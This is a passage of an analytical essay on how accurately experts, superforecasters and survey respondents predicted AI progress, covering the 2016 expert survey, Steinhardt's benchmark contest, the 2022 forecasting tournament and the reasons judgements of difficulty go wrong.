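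A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.22 that someone would have scored by giving every task the same 28% chance, which also comes to nine successes. Levermore reassigned the forecasts to tasks at random and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

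His rounding also made the researchers' score worse. If they had given a task a 10% chance of being done within five years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted that as 10%. Machines had already done six tasks with roughly this kind of forecast, and those six account for about 70% of the total penalty. The researchers probably had some idea of which tasks were easier, but 32 tasks are too few to tell how accurate it was.

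### The same forecasts after ten years

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers for each of its 32 tasks. For 28 of them, the researchers who named years expected at least an even chance of success within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

| Status | Tasks, with the median wait in years |
|---|---|
| Met by February 2023 | winning the World Series of Poker (3), grouping pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object (4.5), learning to sort very long lists (5), answering simple factual questions (5), answering open-ended factual questions (10), answering questions with no settled answer (10), writing simple Python programs (10), transcribing speech (10), making a video of a scene from a new angle (10), explaining a program's moves in a game (10) |
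| Met since | writing a school history essay (7), translating as well as an untrained bilingual person (7) |
| Not met by late 2026 | folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker (5.5) |
| Not met in February 2023, unclear now | Angry Birds (4), StarCraft 2 from a video of the screen (5), half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice (5), telephone banking (6), recognising an object from one labelled picture (8), Go with no more practice games than a person plays (8.5), any computer game after ten minutes (10), all Atari games (10), reading aloud like an actor (10), a 5-kilometre race on two legs (10), assembling any Lego set (10), learning to translate speech from subtitled films (10), a Top 40 song (10), a convincing imitation of a particular singer's songs (10), working out the physical laws of a virtual world (10) |

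Grey and Segerie count the school essay among the milestones that language models reached within months of a later expert survey. The last row is uncertain because Levermore's verdicts are nearly four years old, and several have probably changed. For instance, GPT-6 Astra learned the simple video games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than ordinary people needed, but the survey question covered computer games in general, including difficult ones.

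The accuracy of the researchers' ten-year forecasts depends on how the survey asked the question. Some researchers gave dates, which imply that 18 or 19 of the 32 tasks would be feasible by now. Others gave the chance of success within ten years, and their answers add up to about 13 tasks. The two questions are logically equivalent, yet for a Top 40 song the first group's median answer implied an even chance within ten years, while the second group's was 27.5%. Machines have now done at least 13 of the tasks, counting one in mathematics that the researchers expected much later, so the second group's total was not too high and the first group's may still turn out to be right.

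The researchers who named years may have been overconfident about the tasks they thought easiest. They gave machines at least a 90% chance of succeeding at nine tasks within ten years. By February 2023 machines had done only four of these, and the date for laundry has now passed without success. If the forecasts were sound, about one failure in nine would be expected, but three or more would be hard to put down to chance.

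The largest errors were about mathematics. The median forecast was 35 years for machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, and 50 years for them to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals. Grace and colleagues combined the two ways of asking and give 33.8 and 43.4 years. The researchers who stated probabilities gave each task only a 5% chance of being achieved within ten years.

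AI systems reached Olympiad gold after nine years and were settling open research problems after ten, so contest problems with known solutions are well within their ability. The question about theorems also required the machine to come up with the theorems, whereas OpenAI's model worked from a list of problems that people had posed, so a strict judge might not count that task as done. Even so, machines could do the proving about forty years before the median date.

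Levermore's scoring could not have revealed either mistake, because machines had not yet done either task in 2023. A forecast of 10% therefore lost only 0.01 on each. A forecast can be decades too late and still get nearly full marks if someone scores it before machines have done the task.

### Steinhardt's contest on mathematics and exam questions

Professional forecasters made a similar mistake about mathematics over a much shorter period. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had released the MATH benchmark, paid for forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Forecasters on the site Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

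| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (short videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool a classifier) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Google's result of 50.3% came out on the day of the deadline. A one-day delay would have made the forecasters look much better for 2022 but little better overall, because they had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. Even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who expected slower progress.

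Hypermind limited how wide a range people could state, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the one on MATH. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a forecast without that limit. The score AI reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. A year later he had a better opinion of the experts. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) he compared forecasts that several groups had made in 2022 and ranked them:

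1. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and Steinhardt himself, about equal
2. AI experts in a large forecasting tournament
3. Superforecasters in the same tournament
4. Forecasters on Hypermind

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was good. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range.

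The ranking relies on only two benchmarks. The tournament had asked about 2024, which was still in the future, so Steinhardt judged its participants against Metaculus's latest forecast instead of a result. But his explanation for the experts' improvement is plausible. The year before, he had been thinking of experts' hallway remarks, whereas the tournament's experts gave written probabilities and had a small reward for accuracy. He also suspected that experts who enter a tournament may be better forecasters than their colleagues.

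### The tournament of 2022

Steinhardt's comparison drew on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to what happened on four AI questions, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

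| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. For the Olympiad alone, the superforecasters gave gold a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%, for squared errors of 0.95 and 0.84. Both forecasts were far off, although the experts' was nearly four times as high.

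Some of the superforecasters' errors came from not following the news. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the top of their first-round range for MATH in 2024 was 55%. They had apparently missed that the record had just risen from about 7% to 50%. They raised their forecasts in a later round, and at least one of them cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning.

Across all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Climate technology was one area where both groups overestimated progress. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

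In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts may have known more about AI. But the same pattern would appear if specialists were just more optimistic about their own technology, and four AI questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Individually, members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

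This result covers all 38 questions, not just those about AI. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of certain weapons, or quantities that change slowly. Extending a trend works very well for those. It would probably have done badly on MATH in 2021, when scores were below 7% and had barely begun to rise. In computer Go, where programs had improved steadily for decades, Hiroshi Yamashita's extrapolation was accurate to within a year or two. Trend extrapolation is hard to beat when the trend is long and steady, but new benchmarks seldom have such a trend.

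The tournament's organisers also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust. They found no link between accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the scores cannot settle disagreements about that risk.

### Forecasts about 2025

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

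| Measure | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with known answers) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, with human experts at 1) | about 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
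| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. The respondents did much worse on revenue. The starting figure they received was out of date, but correcting it would have removed only part of the error, because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year and many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

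These respondents were self-selected. Most had worked or studied in AI, generally for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, which suggests that the group was not accurate merely because it expected fast progress. But the respondents were forecasting only a short time ahead, and many could see what OpenAI's o3 model had just done. This helped because predicting a score of 40% on FrontierMath is much easier when models already score 24% than when they score 2%.

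### Todd's scorecard and the expert panel

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, made a much less accurate forecast on the same benchmark. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that he had been more optimistic than most, but his 32% was lower than the score AI Digest's readers had forecast for the end of 2025.

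Todd made the forecast as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute runs it, with monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. Most of its questions concern 2030 or later, but some of the near-term forecasts are already checkable:

- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for each of the panel's groups. Models reached 53% a year before that date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more on the hard problems by 2030.
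- On the use of AI at work, most people expected it to assist with 4% of tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026. By July it was already $100 billion.

The panel was also slow to react to recent progress. METR, a research group, measures how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Todd says models had passed three hours in April, on the version of the measure that requires success 80% of the time. A new METR result appeared before the survey closed, but presumably many panellists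 had already answered or did not revise their answers.

The largest errors were again in mathematics. Between August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more and a quarter put it at 30% or less. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The squared error is 0.04 for a forecast of 81% and 0.49 for one of 30%.

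Todd had given the same kind of result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. Their median was about 28 years too late, even though they had far better evidence than the people who answered in 2016, including AI's silver-medal score at the summer 2024 Olympiad.

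Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected in six months generally took six to eighteen. Todd is scoring his own forecasts along with other people's, and the result favours the view he argued in early 2025, that general AI might arrive by 2030. But he reports his own failures in detail. For example, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

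He and most other forecasters did correctly expect little effect on economic output and employment by now.

### Experts, superforecasters and the choice of questions

On questions about AI benchmarks, experts have done better than superforecasters in both the tournament and Todd's comparison. But expertise is only weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. In the 2016 survey, researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform humans at every task differed greatly by where they had studied, but not clearly by seniority or number of citations. Those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74, so at least one group must be wrong.

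The same long-range forecast can also change quickly. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in 2023, the 2,778 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Sarma and colleagues note that this was 13 years earlier than the date in a survey from the year before. Nobody can score the forecast yet, but such a large change in one year is a reason to doubt that it is accurate to within a decade.

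How accurate forecasters look depends at least as much on which questions are scored as on which people are. *2025 in AI predictions* grades public statements about AI one by one, and several predicted much faster progress than occurred. People tend to quote bold statements, so a list of quotations contains more of them than a survey would. Company leaders look only slightly too optimistic on Todd's questions, but far too optimistic on the self-driving promises that Rodney Brooks checked.

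With new benchmarks, by contrast, forecasters who are unsure tend to err by guessing too low. Researchers usually design a benchmark so that current systems fail it, as they did with MATH in 2021, and a score of 7% has much more room to rise than to fall. The 2016 survey gives a more mixed picture partly because it also included robots, games and songs.

Questions about dates add a further bias. The tournament asked in which year AI would win Olympiad gold. If AI had failed in July 2025, that question would still be open and would not have been counted as a miss. Without it, the average probability that superforecasters gave the AI outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12%, and the experts' average rises from 24.6% to 30%, both of which are still poor.

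The three remaining benchmark outcomes were not independent either. Better language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, so anyone who underestimated those models was likely to miss all three. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how well its probabilities match events. The tournament's four AI results help less with this than four independent results would, because they are closer to a single large surprise.

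## Why judgements of difficulty go wrong

Scores measure how far forecasts missed, but not why. At least five causes could explain the misjudgements in this record, and several can act at once. Most lead experts to overestimate how long progress will take, though some also help explain forecasts that were too optimistic.

### Judging by today's methods

Experts tend to judge a task's difficulty by imagining how they would do it with existing methods. If none of those methods seems to work, success seems far off. David Levy expected that computers would not master Go until about 2035 because he assumed that programmers would have to write down what strong players know.

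In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suspects that researchers who call general AI decades away are estimating how long it would take with their current tools. Those tools improve quickly. When he asked people on Twitter how old a neural-network result has to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, the most common answer was five years.

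Experts judge a task's difficulty by existing methods because those are the only ones they have measurements of. A forecaster who always assumed a better method was coming would have done badly on household robots. Experts go wrong when they turn a sound opinion about current methods into a prediction of when machines will be able to do the task.

### Judging by how the work feels

People find seeing effortless, which misled the early vision researchers into expecting quick success. The effort of research can mislead in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky points out that companies pay researchers to do things that are only just possible, so the work feels hard every year, however fast the field is moving. Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists still had to split atoms by laboriously bombarding them with particles.

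*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a habit that could produce this error. People often answer an easier question in place of a difficult one without noticing. Most people who are told only that a student could read fluently at four guess that the student's final university grade was equally impressive, although the two have little to do with each other. A researcher might similarly answer "How long until machines can do this?" with "How hard does this seem to me?"

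Still, the feeling of difficulty has some value. AI systems solved school problems before contest problems and contest problems before famous conjectures, which is the order nearly any mathematician would have given. The feeling seems to work better for ranking tasks within one field than for comparing tasks across fields, such as vision and algebra, and it is little help in predicting when machines will solve them.

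### Extending a trend while the inputs change

The rate of progress on a problem depends on the people, computing power and data available, so a forecast based on past progress can fail when these change. Rémi Coulom's ten-year estimate for Go was soon out of date because DeepMind brought money and staff to the problem.

Brundage proposed keeping separate records for the same task, one for small teams with modest computers and another for large teams with a lot of hardware. Forecasters could then give a range of dates for different levels of effort. He also suggested that the size of a jump depends on when someone makes the attempt. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later with the same algorithms, better hardware might have taken its program from amateur to superhuman in one leap. The same algorithms probably couldn't have produced a superhuman program on the hardware of 10 or 20 years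 earlier.

Adjusting a trend by judgement can easily make the forecast worse. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual participants did no better than a rule that extended the trend. An expert on Go has no special knowledge of what Google will pay for, and money doesn't reliably speed up progress, as the executives who promised driverless cars found out.

### Adding up the missing parts

Suppose a task needs three inventions, each with an average wait of five years. Someone who imagines them arriving one after another will expect to wait 15 years. But if separate groups are working on all three, and each invention is equally likely to arrive in any year, the average time until the last one is

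$$\frac{5}{3} + \frac{5}{2} + 5 \approx 9.2 \text{ years}$$

The first term is the wait for whichever part comes first, the second is the further wait for the next, and the third is the further wait for the last. The total is even shorter if a single advance supplies two of the parts. The labelled pictures, graphics cards and dropout that AlexNet used all became available within about two years.

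When a system lacks one necessary part, its scores may give little warning that it is close to working. In a 2021 debate with Christiano about how well earlier systems foreshadow later ones, Yudkowsky argued that a program with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may perform far below 95% of its full level. He compared this to an AI system that starts working only when somebody tells its builders about one training trick.

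The same sum can also explain why people are too optimistic. The wait of 9.2 years is almost twice the wait for any single part, so an expert who notices only one of the three missing parts will predict too early a date. In practice, experts rarely list every missing part. The people who promised driverless cars had seen them handle ordinary traffic, but had allowed too little for roadworks and power cuts.

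### Expecting a task to need general understanding

Experts often call a task hard because they think it requires some broad ability. Researchers designed the Winograd schemas, for example, on the assumption that pronoun puzzles needed common sense. If there is a narrower way to do the task, machines may succeed much sooner than experts expect.

Yudkowsky argues that because people are unsure how much thought each task demands, the first impressive things machines do are likely to be those whose difficulty people overestimated most. He writes that when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, we learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier than it had seemed.

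Even experts who were right on average would look too pessimistic for years. If they rate 20 tasks as equally hard, but overestimate the difficulty of some and underestimate that of others, machines will usually do the overestimated tasks first. The experts will look too pessimistic until only the tasks they underestimated remain.

A narrow route is a less convincing explanation for the recent successes. In Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei says the company's 2025 result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Wei was describing his own employer's model, but GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar video games and solved open Erdős problems. It's hard to think of one narrow trick that would do both. Yudkowsky himself took AlphaGo mainly as evidence that existing techniques were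 more general than he had expected, and less as evidence that Go was easy.

### Could AI researchers have learned to judge difficulty?

Kahneman spent much of his career finding flaws in expert intuition, while Klein studied experts whose intuition worked. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about them. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of one good plan straight away and did not need to compare it with others.

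The two expected to disagree and found that they mostly didn't. They concluded that reliable intuition develops only under two conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues. A building about to collapse gives signs of it, but public information hardly helps to predict a share price.
- People must have a chance to learn the cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

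Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

AI researchers are well placed to learn some kinds of judgement. Somebody who trains small networks may find out within hours whether a change reduced the error, and can repeat the exercise hundreds of times. But a prediction of when a breakthrough will come may take decades to check, so a researcher can test only a few in a career. The cues also change when the method does, so a vision researcher learned little from twenty years of working with hand-designed features about what a network could learn for itself.

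Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, and have trouble telling where the boundary lies. A financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well and still have no idea whether its shares are underpriced. Confidence doesn't help them find the boundary, because it often depends on how neatly the evidence fits together, even when the evidence is poor. A researcher who is good at judging which experiments will work could easily feel just as sure about a forecast for the next ten years.

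People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. A milder version of this may have happened with neural networks. If reviewers rejected papers on them and young researchers stayed away, the slow progress that followed would have seemed to prove the reviewers right. Nobody has measured how much this mattered.

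So AI researchers probably could not have learned to predict by intuition when breakthroughs would come. They could have learned to make shorter-term forecasts, and some of those were good, such as the panellist's two-year forecast about Winograd schemas. But even short-term forecasts can fail when the method is changing. Professional forecasters were badly wrong about the MATH benchmark over less than a year.

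The theory covers only intuition, but experts can also calculate. Kahneman and Klein report that simple formulas beat people when the cues are weak, because a formula uses the cues consistently. A formula needs a reliable measure, plenty of similar cases and fairly stable conditions. Computer Go came close to meeting these requirements, but MATH did not, because it was a new benchmark.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

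Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied forecasts of machines with the general abilities of a person. Two colleagues had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature going back to the 1950s, and 95 of them gave some idea of when such machines would arrive. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

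Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. It was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *rested on* expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, among others, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong worked out new figures from a version of the data that sorted people by occupation:

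| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data is very sparse. People trying to build general AI were about as optimistic as futurists, and may have chosen that work because they were optimistic. The figures can't show which group was more accurate.

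It can be reasonable to keep forecasting that general AI is 20 years away. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before each roll, the average wait is 20 rolls, even if the next roll will be a 1. Similarly, if general AI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, "20 years" would be the correct forecast every year until it arrived. But the chance of 60 such years passing without its arrival is only $0.95^{60} \approx 5\%$, so the forecasters of the 1950s were either unlucky or, more probably, too optimistic. Forecasts of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 point to 2027–2037, so it is too early to judge them.

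In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh closely examined five predictions and arguments, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of early AI. Armstrong's summary of the lessons was that experts are generally overconfident, models are better than expert judgement, and predictions of every kind should include more uncertainty.

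### Yudkowsky on breakthroughs nobody sees coming

Yudkowsky holds that even the best-placed experts usually can't tell when a breakthrough is close. By his account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Hardly anyone knew more about these problems than Wright and Fermi. Experts outside the leading project know less, yet the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people can do.

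His explanation is that "fifty years" often means "I don't see how to do this", and that not seeing how feels the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. People also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, so he doesn't claim that success always follows soon after such a remark. Signs that look obvious in a history book were ambiguous when they appeared, because nobody knew which ones would matter.

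Yudkowsky also doubts that most public statements about general AI come from a real attempt to forecast it. He cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. He thinks experts are just as reluctant to look alarmed before their colleagues do.

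Yudkowsky finds further support in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. One group gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better than people within 44 years, while another put full automation of every *occupation* 121 years away. He takes the gap as a sign that the researchers had no real estimate. Commenters on his essay pointed out that the second group had first estimated dates for automating several individual occupations, and may have felt obliged to give a later date for all occupations. That could explain much of the gap, though it hardly makes the answers look more reliable.

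Several people saw the breakthroughs coming, including Hiroshi Yamashita and Michael Bowling in Go, and the Toronto group signalled its ImageNet result in a paper three months earlier. Yudkowsky would reply that nobody could have known in advance whom to believe. This is a weaker claim, and it isn't quite true of Yamashita, whose forecast was supported by thirty years of steady progress. The Riemann hypothesis is a better example for Yudkowsky, because *Scientific American* described it as no closer to being solved about three months before the proof appeared.

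### Christiano on smooth trends

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that measured progress is mostly smooth and that people are surprised largely because they don't track it. He and Yudkowsky debated whether AI will transform the world gradually or very abruptly, and Go became their main test case.

In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano put the best Go programs of 2012 at about 4 or 5 dan. He estimated that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from extra computing power during play. Since programs had been improving by about a stone a year, this was close to the trend. He complained that DeepMind had found an expert with a really bad forecast for its publicity, and that people had given that forecast far too much weight.

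Christiano accepted that jumps happen, but expected them where few people had worked. A large laboratory can leap ahead of a lone programmer because the easy improvements are still available. Once many well-funded groups are competing, somebody has usually tried the easy improvements, so progress becomes steadier. He counted AlexNet among the early prototypes that had brought "giant fast changes in people's views", and thought such surprises were becoming rarer as the field grew.

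He also conceded that AlphaGo Zero was well ahead of the earlier trend. DeepMind rated it about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At the old rate of roughly 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Allowing for better hardware and for ratings that self-play tends to inflate, he first estimated the lead at seven to nine years and then settled on about ten.

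Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen "stones" as the unit afterwards because they made the graph look smooth. Christiano answered that his Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky's more general objection is harder to answer. He agreed that something in the history is always continuous, but said it may not be what people care about. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its uranium pile was almost able to, but it produced hardly any useful power.

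Some of the evidence since 2021 fits Christiano's view poorly. Scores on MATH rose sharply within a year, with almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, and in 2026 famous open problems in mathematics began to be solved far faster than before. He could correctly reply that companies had previously put little money into mathematics, but his rule would then predict jumps wherever people have made little effort so far, including on many of the tasks experts call hard. Forecasters can also choose the wrong trend. OpenAI's o3 was decades ahead of the trend for language models on ARC-AGI, but only months ahead of the trend for contest entries.

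The two men did manage to find one thing to bet on, without money. In Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and put Yudkowsky's figure at 16% or more. If it did, Yudkowsky would earn

$$\log_2 \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

of credit for having given the outcome twice the probability. If it didn't, Christiano would earn only $\log_2(0.92/0.84) \approx 0.13$ bits, because both had expected failure. AI won gold in July 2025, and Christiano conceded.

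He had written beforehand that the result would be little evidence about extrapolation, since there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. By 2025 there was more evidence. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned before the contest that AI was already at a high level, having solved four of the six problems the year before. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged the five solved problems no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth much harder. So although the medal was a bad surprise given Christiano's 2021 forecast, it was not a sudden leap from what AI could do in early 2025.

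### Mitchell and Chollet on what the tests measure

Critics such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet object that machines can pass a test without the ability that made experts call it hard. Experts often give a reason for calling a task hard, such as "this needs common sense". If a program succeeds without common sense, the experts were wrong about the test but may still have been right that common sense is hard for machines. Mitchell made this kind of point about AlphaGo, which could not carry its skill over to a similar game, and Chollet made it about o3.

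Several results suggest that experts sometimes overrated what a test measured, which is a different mistake from underrating machines. Image networks did far worse on household objects photographed at odd angles than on standard test photos, and a tiny network did fairly well on Chollet's first set of grid puzzles.

The objection fails when passing the test is the same as having the ability. Biologists wanted accurate protein structures and got them, and a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be correct if a language model had helped to find it. Herbert Simon's chess forecast was about whether a program would win, not how it would think. The objection is also harder to sustain when one model passes many tests that have little in common, because it would need a different shortcut for each.

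Chollet risks being proved wrong by publishing new tests and saying what would change his mind, unlike a critic who can always say afterwards that a test was the wrong one. Machines have beaten each version of his tests faster than the one before.

### The forecasts people remember

All three arguments depend on examples, and people remember failed forecasts more than correct ones. Suppose perfectly calibrated experts make 200 forecasts, each with 90% confidence, that machines won't do some task within ten years. Machines then do 20 of the tasks, and the other 180 forecasts come true. If writers later quote half of the failures but only one in fifty of the successes, readers see ten bad forecasts and about four good ones. The experts appear to be wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, although they were wrong only 10% of the time.

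Yudkowsky's examples are a biased sample. Writers repeat the remarks of Wright and Fermi because success followed so soon, but nobody collects the predictions of engineers who said "fifty years" about something that took sixty. The five cases in the 2014 paper by Armstrong and his colleagues were also famous ones, according to the paper's title.

Christiano worries that smooth graphs exist mainly where people have measured something for a long time, as they had in chess and Go. Yudkowsky accused people who like smooth graphs of seeking out industries that have them. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every example they could find. AI Impacts looked for jumps and found plenty, which shows that jumps happen but not how often.

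Critics of the tests focus most on those that machines passed by a shortcut. They often cite the Winograd schemas but seldom mention protein structure, where the score measured what biologists wanted.

The best protection is to fix the list of questions before anyone knows the answers. The researchers surveyed in 2016 answered such a list, and the total number of successes they expected by early 2023 was nearly right. Someone who knew only the famous quotations would have expected the researchers to do much worse.
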